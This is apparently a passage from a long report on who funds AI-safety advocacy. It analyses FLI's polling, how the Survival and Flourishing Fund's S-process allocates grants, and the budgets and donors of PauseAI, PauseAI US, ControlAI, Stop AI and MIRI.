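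FLI's main evidence for public support is polling that it commissioned. For the declaration, it commissioned an online survey of 1,004 likely voters, conducted on February 19 and 20, 2026. Respondents chose between two visions of AI. In the first, AI serves people, humans stay in charge, children and privacy are strongly protected, and companies are held responsible for harm. In the second, progress is fast, governments avoid heavy rules, and markets decide what works. Eighty percent chose the first and 10 percent chose the second.

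The choice is lopsided because the first option combines many attractive goals and mentions no drawbacks, such as slower medical progress or higher prices. Respondents who cared only about protecting children had to choose the other goals too. FLI also asked whether people agreed with individual principles, and 69 percent agreed with the prohibition on superintelligence while 9 percent disagreed. Survey respondents tend to agree with statements they are given, so this format can also exaggerate support.

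The margin of error was 4.7 percentage points. A simple random sample of this size would have a margin of about 3, and the difference probably comes from how the pollsters weighted the answers. Neither figure accounts for the wording of the questions, which is the bigger problem. But the majorities are so large that better questions would probably not reverse them. Among Trump voters, 73 percent chose the first vision and 14 percent the second.

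A survey by another organisation had a similar result. In the Program for Public Consultation's *CG Questionnaire Iowa Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), 77 percent of Americans favoured working with other countries on a treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs, including 78 percent of Republicans and 82 percent of Democrats.

In Iowa, one of the first five states where FLI ran ads, 79 percent supported such a treaty, only two points above the national figure. Even a larger gap would prove little without a survey of Iowans from before the ads, and the ads were not about the treaty. A proper test would compare opinion before and after the campaign, both in the five states and in similar states without ads. FLI does not appear to have published such a comparison.

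If most people already favoured regulation, the ads could not raise support much. Their more realistic aim was to make people care enough about AI for it to affect their vote, or to convince politicians that it might. Polls on support for regulation don't measure this. Pollsters would have to ask voters how important AI is to them compared with issues such as the economy or health care.

After the November 2026 midterm elections, FLI's head of US policy, Kleinman, claimed a victory, arguing in *Statement* (2026) that voters in both Republican and Democratic states had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI and rebuked those who took money from Silicon Valley. Kleinman gave no figures and did not attribute any result to FLI's ads. But Transformer's analysis of the same elections, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), found that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside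 some local races and ballot measures.

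## How does the Survival and Flourishing Fund decide, and how much reaches campaigners?

FLI's directors can start a campaign as soon as they agree on one, but a group that wants money from SFF must first be scored by outside evaluators. Their scores go into an algorithm, and a donor, nearly always Jaan Tallinn, can then change the result. Advocacy groups won only about 15 percent of the money in SFF's 2025 round, and SFF's own evaluators did not fund a pause group until 2026, even though one enthusiastic evaluator can be enough to get an unpopular group funded, which should favour campaigners.

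### Tallinn and the origin of the fund

Tallinn worked on Skype and was a founding engineer of Kazaa, a file-sharing service, according to SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023), a short biography for a conference in Singapore. Kahn wrote in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (2020) that Tallinn had arguably done more about the danger of AI than any other technology investor, though he was far less well known than Elon Musk.

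Semafor's *Co-founder of Skype invested in hot AI startups but thinks he failed* reported that by 2023 Tallinn thought the best thing governments could do about AI was to cap the computing power companies may use to train new models. He held this view despite having invested in Anthropic, one of the companies such a cap would affect.

SFF publishes the philanthropic priorities of Tallinn, its main donor, as guidance for each round. These include measures to restrict AI, though evaluators may also support other work. So if SFF gave little to groups that want a pause, it was not because Tallinn opposed restrictions.

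The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that Tallinn had financed. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who co-founded that charity, set up SFF with Tallinn's support and helped design how it chooses grants. SFF describes itself as a "virtual fund" because it mainly organises applications and evaluations for donors, who keep their money until the end of the process. It also has a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

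The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds grew quickly. The figures below are sums of the totals in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and later announcements, with two gaps filled from its list of grants.

| Year | Total | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.9M | Two rounds |
| 2020 | $5.4M | Two rounds |
| 2021 | $19.4M | Two rounds |
| 2022 | $18.1M | Two rounds |
| 2023 | $42.3M | Includes $9.6M from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme |
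| 2024 | $40.6M | Includes $16.6M from the Initiative Committee |
| 2025 | $34.9M | One round |
| 2026 | $63.6M | Main round only |

The Initiative Committee makes grants that nobody has applied for. Including its grants and Lightspeed's, the total for 2019 to 2025 is about $164 million. Longterm Wiki, an automatically compiled database, lists $152 million for the same period. Excluding Lightspeed's grants from the larger total removes most of the difference.

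Tallinn also gives outside SFF. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025) reports $51 million in grants for 2024, about $10 million more than SFF's total that year, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same payments.

Other donors, including FLI, have joined some rounds. In the second half of 2023, FLI gave $1.5 million through SFF, all of it to four research and policy organisations. SFF had awarded FLI $640,000 in its rounds in 2019 and 2020, a large sum for FLI before the Shiba Inu gift.

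### How the S-process works

The S in S-process stands for "simulation". SFF invites recommenders, whom it selects together with the donor; there were twelve in 2025. They must skim every eligible application, but they study only some closely.

Recommenders don't vote yes or no on applications. For each one that interests them, they draw up a marginal utility function, which shows how much they value the next dollar to that applicant given how much it has already received. For example, the first $100,000 might be very valuable because it keeps a small group running, while the fifth $100,000 might pay for a nicer office and be worth much less.

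An algorithm then lets the recommenders take turns. At each turn, it assigns some money to the applicant for whom that recommender values the next dollar most. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) said that recommenders see the simulated grants, vote on which applications to discuss, debate them and revise their numbers. The numbers become final at the end of the last meeting.

Tallinn, the donor, evaluates the recommenders in a similar way and does not have to score the applicants himself. He draws up functions for the value of letting each recommender allocate another dollar, so those he trusts more can allocate more money.

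To see how the two levels fit together, suppose a donor has $300,000, two recommenders called Ana and Ben, and three applicants. The recommenders rate the value of each successive $100,000 as follows.

| Applicant | Ana: first $100,000 | Ana: second $100,000 | Ben: first $100,000 | Ben: second $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Think tank | 8 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Protest group | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

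The donor values letting Ana allocate a first $100,000 at 10 and a second at 8. For Ben, the values are 9 and 5. The three highest values are 10, 9 and 8, so Ana allocates $200,000 and Ben allocates $100,000. Ana goes first and picks the laboratory, then Ben picks the protest group. On her second turn, Ana picks the think tank, which she values at 8, over more money for the laboratory, which she values at 6. Each applicant gets $100,000, even though Ana thinks the protest group is worthless and the donor has less trust in Ben than in Ana.

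If the donor had averaged the two sets of scores, the protest group would have received nothing. Its first $100,000 would have scored 3, behind the laboratory's first (7), the think tank's first (5.5) and the laboratory's second (4).

The donor's trust matters just as much. If the donor valued Ben's second $100,000 at 8.5, Ben would allocate $200,000, all of it to the protest group. The think tank would get nothing, even though nobody had changed their mind about any applicant.

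SFF's real rounds have many more applicants and smaller steps, but SFF intends this effect. It notes in its announcements that the system favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable. Recommenders can't veto a grant, but they can publicly disown it, and SFF then marks it with an asterisk. Only two awards in 2025 had asterisks, one to a fertility company and one to a technology company, so no recommender publicly disowned a grant to an advocacy group that year.

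Finally, the donor can adjust the amounts or ignore the process. In 2023, before the round was over, Tallinn gave $1 million to the research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by Max Tegmark, FLI's president. The S-process later recommended $223,000 for the same group.

### Speculation grants, tracks and matching pledges

Recommenders are obliged to consider an application only if it already has a speculation grant. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the speculators, who can approve these grants at any time of year. The money usually arrives within a month, whereas a full round takes six to eight months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds already had a speculation grant. Recommenders can add an application that lacks one but rarely do. A controversial group therefore usually needs the support of both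 a speculator and a recommender.

SFF subtracts the speculation grant from the final award. If the final award is smaller, the group keeps the whole speculation grant anyway.

Since 2024 SFF has divided its recommenders into three tracks. The Main Track has six, and the Freedom and Fairness Tracks have three each. The *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* invites work on free speech, privacy and self-governing territories for the Freedom Track, and on monopolies, discrimination and the interests of poorer countries for the Fairness Track. All recommenders can support any eligible application, so these descriptions are a poor guide to what they fund. A simulated thirteenth evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, allocates some money using the average of all the recommenders' functions, which gives projects with broad but mild support a chance.

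Matching pledges began in 2025. An applicant can ask to make some or all of its award conditional on raising money elsewhere, and it chooses the rate, from $0.25 to $4 of Tallinn's money for each outside dollar. In return, the algorithm boosts its application to reflect the extra money it would have to raise.

Organisations chose very different matching rates. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose three to one, so it needed only $90,000 from others to claim its $270,000. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, chose the lowest rate and had to raise about $2.8 million to claim $696,000.

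Tallinn described an experiment, apparently this one, meant to get applicants to raise money more widely because competition for SFF's funds had become so heavy. One of the 2024 recommenders had likewise concluded in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* that money for AI safety had not kept up with the field's growth. Matching pledges suit organisations with many potential donors, but they are riskier for groups with few other options, as many campaign groups were.

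### The 2025 round

The recommendations came to $34.33 million, well above SFF's estimate of $10 million to $20 million. About $9.7 million of this was in matching pledges, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

SFF had expected the three recommenders on its Freedom Track to allocate between $2 million and $4 million, but they allocated $13.99 million, nearly as much as the six on the Main Track. Most of the Freedom Track's money went to applications that weren't aimed only at freedom, since those that were got just $1.11 million in the whole round.

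One of the largest awards, $1,607,000, went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does research but also argues publicly for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Freedom Track recommenders were responsible for $1,561,000 (97 percent). The Main Track added $46,000, and the Fairness Track and the Synthetic Mean Recommender added nothing. MIRI's case is close to that of Ben's protest group in the example, except that a conflict of interest may explain why the Main Track gave it so little. Two of that track's six recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI.

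Of SFF's $1,607,000 award to MIRI, $1,392,000 was a one-to-one matching pledge with a deadline of December 31, 2025. The other $215,000 began as a speculation grant, but SFF lists the whole award as a matching pledge, so MIRI may have had to raise about $1.6 million from other donors to receive all of it.

### Counting the advocacy grants

SFF does not label its grants by tactic, so any total for advocacy depends on which organisations are counted. A narrow list for 2025 has six organisations, all of which put much of their effort into influencing the public, legislators or the courts.

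| Organisation | Why it is on the list | Award |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Polls Americans about AI and publicises the results | $1,635,000 |
| MIRI | Argues publicly for a halt to superintelligence | $1,607,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Lobbies for AI safety laws | $772,000 |
| Encode | Campaigns for AI laws | $516,000 |
| Center for Humane Technology | Warns the public about harm from technology | $468,000 |
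| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | Uses the law to press for safety | $150,000 |
| Total | | $5,148,000 |

The six groups' total is 15 percent of the round. That share depends heavily on whether polling by the AI Policy Institute counts as campaigning and whether MIRI is mainly a research institute. The two groups account for 63 percent of the total, and excluding both would reduce the share to less than 6 percent. The table also includes matching pledges, which were not certain to be paid. Without them, the six groups had about $3.5 million.

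A wider list adds four organisations that try to change what people think about AI without necessarily campaigning for anything:

- the AI Futures Project ($2,035,000), known for its detailed scenario of how AI might take over
- Palisade Research ($1,133,000), which demonstrates dangerous behaviour by AI systems
- the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism ($783,000), which trains and supports reporters
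- CivAI ($600,000), which builds demonstrations of what AI can do.

With these, the total is $9.7 million, or 28 percent. Tarbell is the most doubtful inclusion, since journalists are supposed to decide for themselves what to report. A broader definition could also include organisations that grade AI companies or help to draft laws. Adding AI Lab Watch, SaferAI, the Secure AI Project and the Center for AI Safety itself would bring the share to about 32 percent, which still leaves about two thirds of the money for other work.

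Freedom Track recommenders gave the six groups on the narrow list 21 percent of the money they placed, Main Track recommenders gave them 13 percent, and Fairness Track recommenders gave them nothing. The Synthetic Mean Recommender, which averages the evaluators' opinions, gave them 6 percent. Its share may be lower partly because the algorithm had already met some groups' needs with other recommenders' money. Still, the gap suggests that advocacy did better under SFF's rules than it would have under a simple average.

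Neither PauseAI nor ControlAI is on SFF's list of awards for 2025. SFF names only successful applicants, so they may not have applied, or may have failed to get a speculation grant. A shortage of money in the round was probably not the reason. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) uses the same scores to simulate what recommenders would have funded with another $5 million or $15 million. With the extra $15 million, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund would have received $840,000 more and the Center for Humane Technology $440,000 more, but neither pause group's own organisation would have received an award.

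### Pause and campaign groups in other years

Some money that SFF announced did reach pause campaigners in 2023, but SFF's own recommenders had not chosen them. The announcement for the second half of that year included grants from Lightspeed Grants, which had different recommenders and Tallinn as its largest donor. Lightspeed gave $20,000 to PauseAI, $88,900 to a project called Elmore AI Moratorium Movement and $30,000 to another called Colbourn AGI Moratorium. These three grants totaled $138,900, or 0.7 percent of the $21.29 million that SFF announced. Lightspeed also gave $250,000 to the Campaign for Responsible AI and $404,200 to a project on AI safety litigation.

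The same announcement included a $600,000 speculation grant for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The grant went through Survival and Flourishing Corp, which develops SFF's software, rather than through a donor-advised fund, probably because many sponsors of such funds avoid lobbying groups.

The Action Fund was also the largest advocacy recipient in 2024, with $1,621,000. Tallinn was on the board of its sister charity, the Center for AI Safety, at the end of 2023. He may have had some influence on this award, since he decides how much money each recommender can place, but six Main Track recommenders also had a say, and their track supplied 93 percent of the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists smaller awards to the Center for AI Policy ($288,000), LASST ($278,000), the AI Policy Institute ($142,000), MIRI ($54,000),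 Encode ($50,000) and The Midas Project ($31,000).

No pause group won an award in the 2024 round, and PauseAI US complained on Manifund about how the round had treated it. The closest to a pause grant was $135,000 for a project called AGI Inherent Non-Safety, all of it from the Freedom Track.

That year the Initiative Committee spent a similar share of its grant money, 15 percent, on advocacy and publicity. It gave $1 million to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, $300,000 to the AI Policy Institute and $1.2 million to an AI safety project at HitRecord, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's media company. Its largest grant by far, $4 million, went to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal.

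In 2026, PauseAI Global won $1,497,000, the tenth largest award of the round and about 75 times what PauseAI had received through Lightspeed in 2023. PauseAI Deutschland won $38,000. Of the six groups on the narrow list for 2025, only LASST won another award, of $1,012,000. The 2026 list again did not include ControlAI.

| Round | Narrow count of advocacy | Share of the round | Pause groups |
|---|---|---|---|
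| Second half of 2023, with Lightspeed | $1.4M | 7% | $138,900 |
| 2024 | $2.5M | 13% | $0 |
| 2025 | $5.1M | 15% | $0 |
| 2026 | $2.5M | 4% | $1,535,000 |

The wider count also fell, from 28 percent in 2025 to about 11 percent in 2026. SFF gave pause groups more in 2026 than ever before, even though the share of its money for advocacy dropped by almost three quarters.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund credits many of the 2026 grants jointly to Tallinn and Moskovitz, with a separate amount for each. Moskovitz's amounts add up to about $29 million. The narrow list got 4.4 percent of Tallinn's money and 3.6 percent of Moskovitz's, so the addition of a new donor did not cause the drop. Moskovitz also supplied $480,000 of the award to PauseAI Global, so both donors contributed to the shift towards a pause group.

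The groups that disappeared from the list may not have applied, or may have found other donors. But SFF's method also makes large swings likely. Its recommenders change from round to round, so an advocacy group can drop off the list because the person who favored it was not a recommender that year. One or two awards also make up most of the advocacy money each time. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund received two thirds of it in 2024, and PauseAI Global and LASST received nearly all of it in 2026.

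### A general funder with wider tastes

Most of SFF's money has gone to the same kinds of work that Coefficient supports, and sometimes to the same organisations. Redwood Research won $2.4 million in SFF's 2022 and 2023 rounds, and Epoch AI won $646,000 in 2026. Both also received far larger grants from Coefficient. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), about 86 percent of the 2025 round went to AI and 7 percent to biosecurity. The advocates on the narrow list account for less than a fifth of the AI money.

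SFF's grantmaking was also broader in ways other than advocacy. Its recommenders have supported life extension, new self-governing cities, and in 2022 a group that encourages people to have more children. In 2026 they awarded $295,000 to the Institute for Family Studies, the conservative think tank that endorsed FLI's Pro-Human declaration. Few of these choices have anything to do with public pressure on AI companies. They result from SFF letting individual recommenders back projects that their colleagues might not.

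For the recipients, though, the size of a grant matters more than its share of SFF's budget. The $5.1 million for the narrow list in 2025 was only a little less than FLI spent on marketing and communications that year, and even $31,000 mattered to a group as small as The Midas Project. SFF made large donations available to more kinds of advocacy, but until 2026 these grants went mostly to groups that lobbied, polled, litigated or campaigned for particular laws. Until then, groups that wanted to halt AI development had to raise most of their money elsewhere.

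## Who pays for the groups that demand a pause or a ban?

Pause groups run on volunteers and often ask for small donations. But PauseAI, which has national groups in more than fifteen countries, had received more than half of its money from FLI by the end of 2025, and at most 8 percent from small donors. PauseAI US, a separate organisation, has also relied on a few large gifts. Both have come close to running out of money. ControlAI and MIRI, which want a ban on superintelligence, have much more to spend.

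### PauseAI's donors

PauseAI campaigns for a treaty to pause the development of the most advanced general-purpose AI. According to the group, volunteers started it in 2023, and it has been a registered foundation since February 2024. The gifts on its published donor list came to about €715,000 by December 2025, and Longterm Wiki's *PauseAI* gives the same total.

| Donor to PauseAI, 2023 to 2025 | Amount | Share |
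|---|---|---|
| FLI | €423,000 | 59% |
| Greg Colbourn, an individual donor | €95,000 | 13% |
| Conjointly, a market research company | €83,000 | 12% |
| Lightspeed Grants | €46,000 | 6% |
| SFF | €9,500 | 1% |
| Everyone else | about €58,500 | 8% |

The last row is an upper limit for small donors because it may include a few gifts of several thousand euros, but it leaves out money that supporters gave directly to national groups. Still, the top three donors supplied 84 percent of the total, so even doubling the small gifts would have changed little.

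PauseAI depended on FLI much as FLI depends on the Lightcone Foundation, except that PauseAI had no endowment supporting it. FLI's money came originally from Vitalik Buterin's gift, so more than half of PauseAI's income came indirectly from the sale of meme coins.

Two of the smaller entries seem to match grants from earlier years. Lightspeed's €46,000 is about $50,000, the total of its 2023 grants to PauseAI ($20,000) and to Colbourn's project for a moratorium ($30,000), so Colbourn's grant probably ended up with PauseAI. SFF's €9,500 is probably a speculation grant, since SFF's main rounds gave PauseAI nothing before 2026.

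PauseAI also receives free advertising from Google, and its roadmap lists the grant, worth $10,000 a month, among its achievements. PauseAI supporters have marched to the offices of Google DeepMind, but Google gives such credits to many charities.

Ordinary supporters give PauseAI a great deal, but mostly as unpaid work, which cannot cover expenses such as salaries or a conference hall. Maxime Fournes, now the chief executive, worked full-time for PauseAI without a salary for two years, mostly building the French group. Another volunteer, a software developer, quit a job to volunteer full-time from March 2026.

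### The October deadline

In June 2026 da Rui and Fournes warned in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that PauseAI had money for only four more months. They reported that its work since 2023 had cost less than $600,000. The donor list totals €715,000, or roughly $800,000, which leaves about $200,000 unaccounted for. Some of that was presumably the reserve that had to last until October, and the cost figure may leave out some money that PauseAI passed on to others.

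The two set out what PauseAI would do at three levels of funding.

| Yearly budget | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $300,000 | The existing executive team and two conferences a year to train organisers |
| $1 million | An operations director, two regional organisers, a policy director and a fundraiser, plus seed money for new chapters, especially in Asia |
| $3.5 million | Five regional organisers, senior lobbyists in places such as Britain and the EU, a content team, the first paid campaigns, and about ten times as much for chapters |

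Even the highest of these budgets is less than half of what FLI said its Protect What's Human advertisements could cost. The table also shows how little PauseAI had relied on advertising until then. It got its publicity from journalists, who covered events such as a march in London in February 2026 with about 300 participants. Da Rui and Fournes called the march the largest AI safety protest to date.

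SFF's 2026 round awarded $1,497,000 to PauseAI Global, the international organisation. That would cover five years at the lowest budget level or eighteen months at the middle one, and is nearly twice what all donors had given in the previous three years. If SFF's donors pay it in full, FLI's share of everything PauseAI has received will fall from 59 to about 20 percent. Small donors' share will fall below 3 percent, unless they gave much more in 2026 than before.

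It is less certain that the money arrived before October. In the comments on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, a 2026 post, one participant wrote that SFF had blocked all funding for advocacy and had told PauseAI Global that it could not get a grant for this reason. The participant added that SFF also ruled out anything resembling a call for violence, defined so broadly that it included jokes by fictional characters.

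SFF's list of awards does not fit this account, because it includes PauseAI Global and the litigation group LASST, both of which do advocacy. The commenter may have described an earlier stage of the round, or SFF may have changed its mind, or it may have announced an award and then attached conditions or delayed the payment. The published list is better evidence than the comment, which is one person's report of what SFF told somebody else, but the list doesn't show when PauseAI could start to spend the money.

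### What uncertainty does to an organisation

Short-term funding leaves posts empty. In 2025 PauseAI advertised four paid positions: a policy director, a community manager, and leaders for the British and French groups. A year later the policy director was back on the list of people PauseAI would hire if it had $1 million a year, so either nobody had taken the job or the person had not stayed. PauseAI had already planned to hire a policy director in an older roadmap, written when it had about €90,000 in the bank and almost everyone worked for free. It intended to fill the post once it had raised €600,000.

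The $1 million budget also includes a post for a fundraiser. Da Rui and Fournes said this was so that PauseAI would never again be a single grant away from closing. Small organisations often cannot afford a fundraiser, so their executives have to raise money themselves and have less time for the work that might impress donors.

Uncertainty also affects volunteers. One reader of the appeal asked how PauseAI had told volunteers and local organisers about the October deadline, reasoning that people who give up much of their time would want to know whether the central organisation would still exist in six months. National groups work mostly by themselves but rely on the central organisation for training, shared software and coordinated campaigns. According to da Rui and Fournes, around 200 people were applying to volunteer every month, more than PauseAI could take in.

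PauseAI responded to the funding shortage partly by adopting a federal structure, in which national chapters become separate legal entities and raise their own money. For PauseAI UK, this meant losing its only source of income. Miller, its director, wrote in *One year of PauseAI UK* that PauseAI Global had paid all its costs, about £100,000 a year, but could continue only until the end of June 2026. PauseAI UK had no confirmed money after that.

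The funding was due to end at a bad time for the British group, which was growing. Attendance at its protests had doubled about every seven months, and the march in London had taken place only four months before the cutoff. But £100,000 is more than 40 percent of the $300,000 a year that PauseAI Global itself needed to survive, which helps explain why it could not go on paying.

PauseAI France is the best example of a chapter that supports itself. It has more than a hundred paying members, employs its own staff and started ten local groups in the first half of 2026. Membership fees alone can hardly pay for this. If a hundred members each paid €10 a month, the chapter would have €12,000 a year, less than one full-time salary. It must have several hundred members, much higher fees or some larger donors as well. Even so, regular fees give it predictable income, which PauseAI Global lacks.

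PauseAI Deutschland, the German chapter, received $38,000 from SFF in 2026. By then it had briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag and persuaded 152 professors to sign a statement calling for red lines. The grant shows that a national chapter can approach a large funder on its own, though this may be harder in countries where hardly anyone funds AI safety.

### PauseAI US

PauseAI US is a San Francisco charity run by Holly Elmore. Its early funding was closer to small donations than PauseAI's was. In 2023 Elmore received gifts of between $400 and $10,000 from individuals, which together were enough for her to organise full-time. Lightspeed's grant of $88,900 that year was much larger than any of these gifts.

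In 2024 PauseAI US received several speculation grants from SFF, so Elmore had some reason to expect more, but the group received nothing in the main round. Elmore admitted to being unprepared, because the group had never had to do much fundraising. By November it was fully funded only until the end of the year.

Elmore then appealed to the public, and several people gave. Manifund's *PauseAI US* page includes one gift of $90,000, along with gifts of $5,000, $850 and $400. PauseAI US withdrew $100,000 from this account in two transfers, so one donor seems to have supplied about nine tenths of the money. The group's total revenue for 2024 was $288,319, according to the tax return that Longterm Wiki cites. If the $90,000 arrived by the end of that year, it made up nearly a third of the total.

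FLI has since become an important funder here too. Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026), a page dated May 12, records a recommended $200,000 grant for raising public awareness and involving local communities. The amount equals more than two thirds of the group's 2024 revenue.

The group remains very small, with three employees in mid-2026: Elmore, Felix De Simone and Alvaro Cuba. Cuba is the development director, so a third of the staff worked on raising money. When a possible donor commented on PauseAI's June appeal to express interest, Cuba replied there and offered to talk.

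A PauseAI US staff member described the group's main priority as getting volunteers across the country to meet the staff of their members of Congress. Relying on volunteers saves a small charity money and helps it stay within the legal limit on lobbying. If PauseAI US has chosen the IRS's numerical test and spends about as much each year as it took in during 2024, it can spend roughly $58,000 a year on lobbying. The test counts only spending, so volunteers who travel to a congressional office at their own expense use almost none of this allowance.

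### Two groups with one name

In 2026 PauseAI publicly withdrew its support from PauseAI US. It objected to Elmore's attacks on the character of individuals, including people who work at AI companies or cooperate with them. PauseAI wants to win over people in the AI safety field, and it said it would criticise actions rather than people. Elmore and the PauseAI US staff think it is right to tell people who help build dangerous systems that they are doing something morally wrong.

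The dispute matters for fundraising because many donors do not distinguish between the two groups. One commenter, whom Elmore had criticized, refused to give money to PauseAI Global as long as it shared a name with PauseAI US. Another argued that each group's actions would affect the other's reputation, whatever their legal status. But the confrontational style also attracts donors. A third commenter read Elmore's posts after seeing the criticism, liked much of what was there, and became more interested in giving. The commenter wanted to fund a group that would not soon receive large donations from Anthropic's employees, and PauseAI US seemed unlikely to get them.

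Geography and tax law also divide donors. One person who thought highly of PauseAI's strategy had not donated because the group does not work in the United States or China, where companies develop the most powerful systems. A treaty would most need to bind these two countries. The same person guessed that American advocacy was about three times as likely to produce a treaty as Australian advocacy, but admitted that there was no evidence for the number. A director of PauseAI Australia replied that Australia is an ally of the United States and a major trading partner of China, so its government could press both. Another volunteer added that proposals from countries outside the rivalry are easier for either side to accept.

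These replies are reasonable, but they depend on several governments acting together, so they are a better argument for funding many chapters than for funding any single one. The donor's objection is also a reason to fund PauseAI US, which PauseAI had just disowned. American tax rules are another, because PauseAI US is a US charity and can easily receive grants from donor-advised funds. The donor who liked Elmore's posts held most of their charitable money in such a fund.

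### How small gifts arrive

PauseAI raises small sums through bank transfers and PayPal payments, including recurring ones, and by selling merchandise. It recommends bank transfers, which it says are probably the cheapest method. When someone buys from its shop with a non-US credit card, the payment company takes 3.9 percent plus 30 cents, which is about 10 percent of a $5 purchase but only a little over 4 percent of a $100 one.

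PauseAI US has used donation websites to raise money for specific needs, such as software to keep track of its supporters. On Manifund, applicants explain publicly what they want to do and how much they need, and anyone can question them or contribute. This helps groups that have no contacts among rich donors, though it also lets critics read their applications.

At Christmas 2025, a few PauseAI supporters offered to match up to €21,000 in donations, according to the group's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*. If other donors gave the full amount, PauseAI would receive €42,000, enough for about two months at its lowest budget.

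The EA Forum, a website for people interested in effective altruism (using evidence to do as much good as possible), has held a "donation election" in which users vote on how to divide a shared pot of money. Elmore's *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* asked for their votes and explained that PauseAI US was a different legal entity from the other PauseAI groups, which the ballot had left unclear. PauseAI US was doing well at that point, and its strongest rival was the Animal Welfare Fund, which supports work to help farm animals.

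Some individuals compare groups in detail before they give, much as a foundation would. *Where I am donating in 2024*, by one such donor, put PauseAI US among five top candidates, along with MIRI and the Center for AI Policy. PauseAI Global and ControlAI were in the next group, which the donor would have supported if they had had more money. The donor thought well of FLI and the Center for AI Safety but excluded them because they were not short of funds. Donors who reason like this can help a neglected group a great deal, but they will stop giving once a large funder arrives. After its SFF award, PauseAI Global may look less deserving to them than PauseAI UK.

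Small donations are therefore more useful than their total suggests. They can keep a group running while it waits for a large grant, and a long membership list helps it persuade politicians that it speaks for voters. But no pause group has yet shown that it can pay for an international organisation with small donations.

### Stop AI

Stop AI, a group in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban on building superhuman AI and uses civil disobedience, such as blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. It became more widely known in April 2026, when groups that oppose AI development faced questions after an attack on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) profiles it alongside PauseAI.

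Little is known about how Stop AI pays for its activities. It received none of the grants that SFF made to pause groups in its rounds from late 2023 to 2026. It may not need much, since blocking a door takes time but little money apart from legal fees. Its tactics would also put off most institutional donors. A charitable foundation takes a legal risk if it funds deliberate law-breaking, and after an act of violence it may not want to be linked to any group that people associate with radical protest.

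Other campaigners have the same reason to keep away. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that PauseAI would not ally with anyone it expected to foster violence. They describe its marches as a peaceful way to show how many people care about the issue, and they want PauseAI to look like a mainstream organisation. They hold this position on principle, but it also makes PauseAI easier to fund.

### ControlAI and the price of an audience

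ControlAI calls for a ban on superintelligence, but it works more like a professional lobbying and media organisation than a protest movement. Fournes put its budget at about ten times PauseAI's. This suggests between $2 million and $3 million a year, depending on whether the estimate uses PauseAI's average spending since 2023 or the minimum it needed in 2026. FLI spent more than this on marketing alone in 2025.

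Jaan Tallinn is one of ControlAI's backers. ControlAI is not on SFF's lists of awards for 2025 or 2026, so he has probably funded it outside the S-process. It is unclear how much he gives or who supplies the rest.

The money pays for staff who brief politicians one at a time. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI has since expanded abroad, lobbying in the United States and attending an event at the Bundestag with PauseAI's German chapter.

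Money also buys attention. One paid collaboration drew about 200 times as many views as all the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and early 2026. PauseAI has sometimes reached large audiences without paying. Many of Fournes's podcast appearances in France passed 100,000 views. But this depended on hosts wanting to interview Fournes, while ControlAI can choose which creators to work with and repeat what works.

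Fournes argues that the two organisations do different jobs. In this view, signatures and newsletter subscriptions are the visible part of public support, and PauseAI builds the deeper support beneath it, in which people take up the cause themselves and persuade their friends. As evidence that lobbyists need this deeper support, da Rui and Fournes describe a Brussels conference where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI but asked for more public support. A politician convinced by a good briefing may still do nothing because no voters have raised the subject.

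A commenter who knows PauseAI's French work well was only partly convinced. The commenter pointed out that the US government had banned Fable, an AI model, without any visible public pressure, and that opinion polls can already show legislators how their voters feel. Civil servants may not care much about public pressure or polls. Fournes conceded that governments sometimes act without public pressure, but replied that a new president can reverse a predecessor's decision overnight, and that a treaty would need support that outlasts a change of government.

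FLI's statement on superintelligence had attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI, and the same commenter wondered whether people who agree with a pause prefer not to be associated with the group. Fournes attributed the difference to resources, noting that FLI had spent $17 million in 2024. Money is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. FLI's 2023 letter cost little and spread widely, and Fournes accepted that some prominent scientists, such as Yoshua Bengio, keep their distance from PauseAI to protect their position in the middle ground.

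### MIRI's turn to the public

MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, spent most of its history on theoretical research into how to build an advanced AI that would reliably pursue its makers' goals. At the beginning of 2024 it announced that it would now put policy and public communication first, because it had concluded that the research was very unlikely to succeed in time. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that calls for an international halt.

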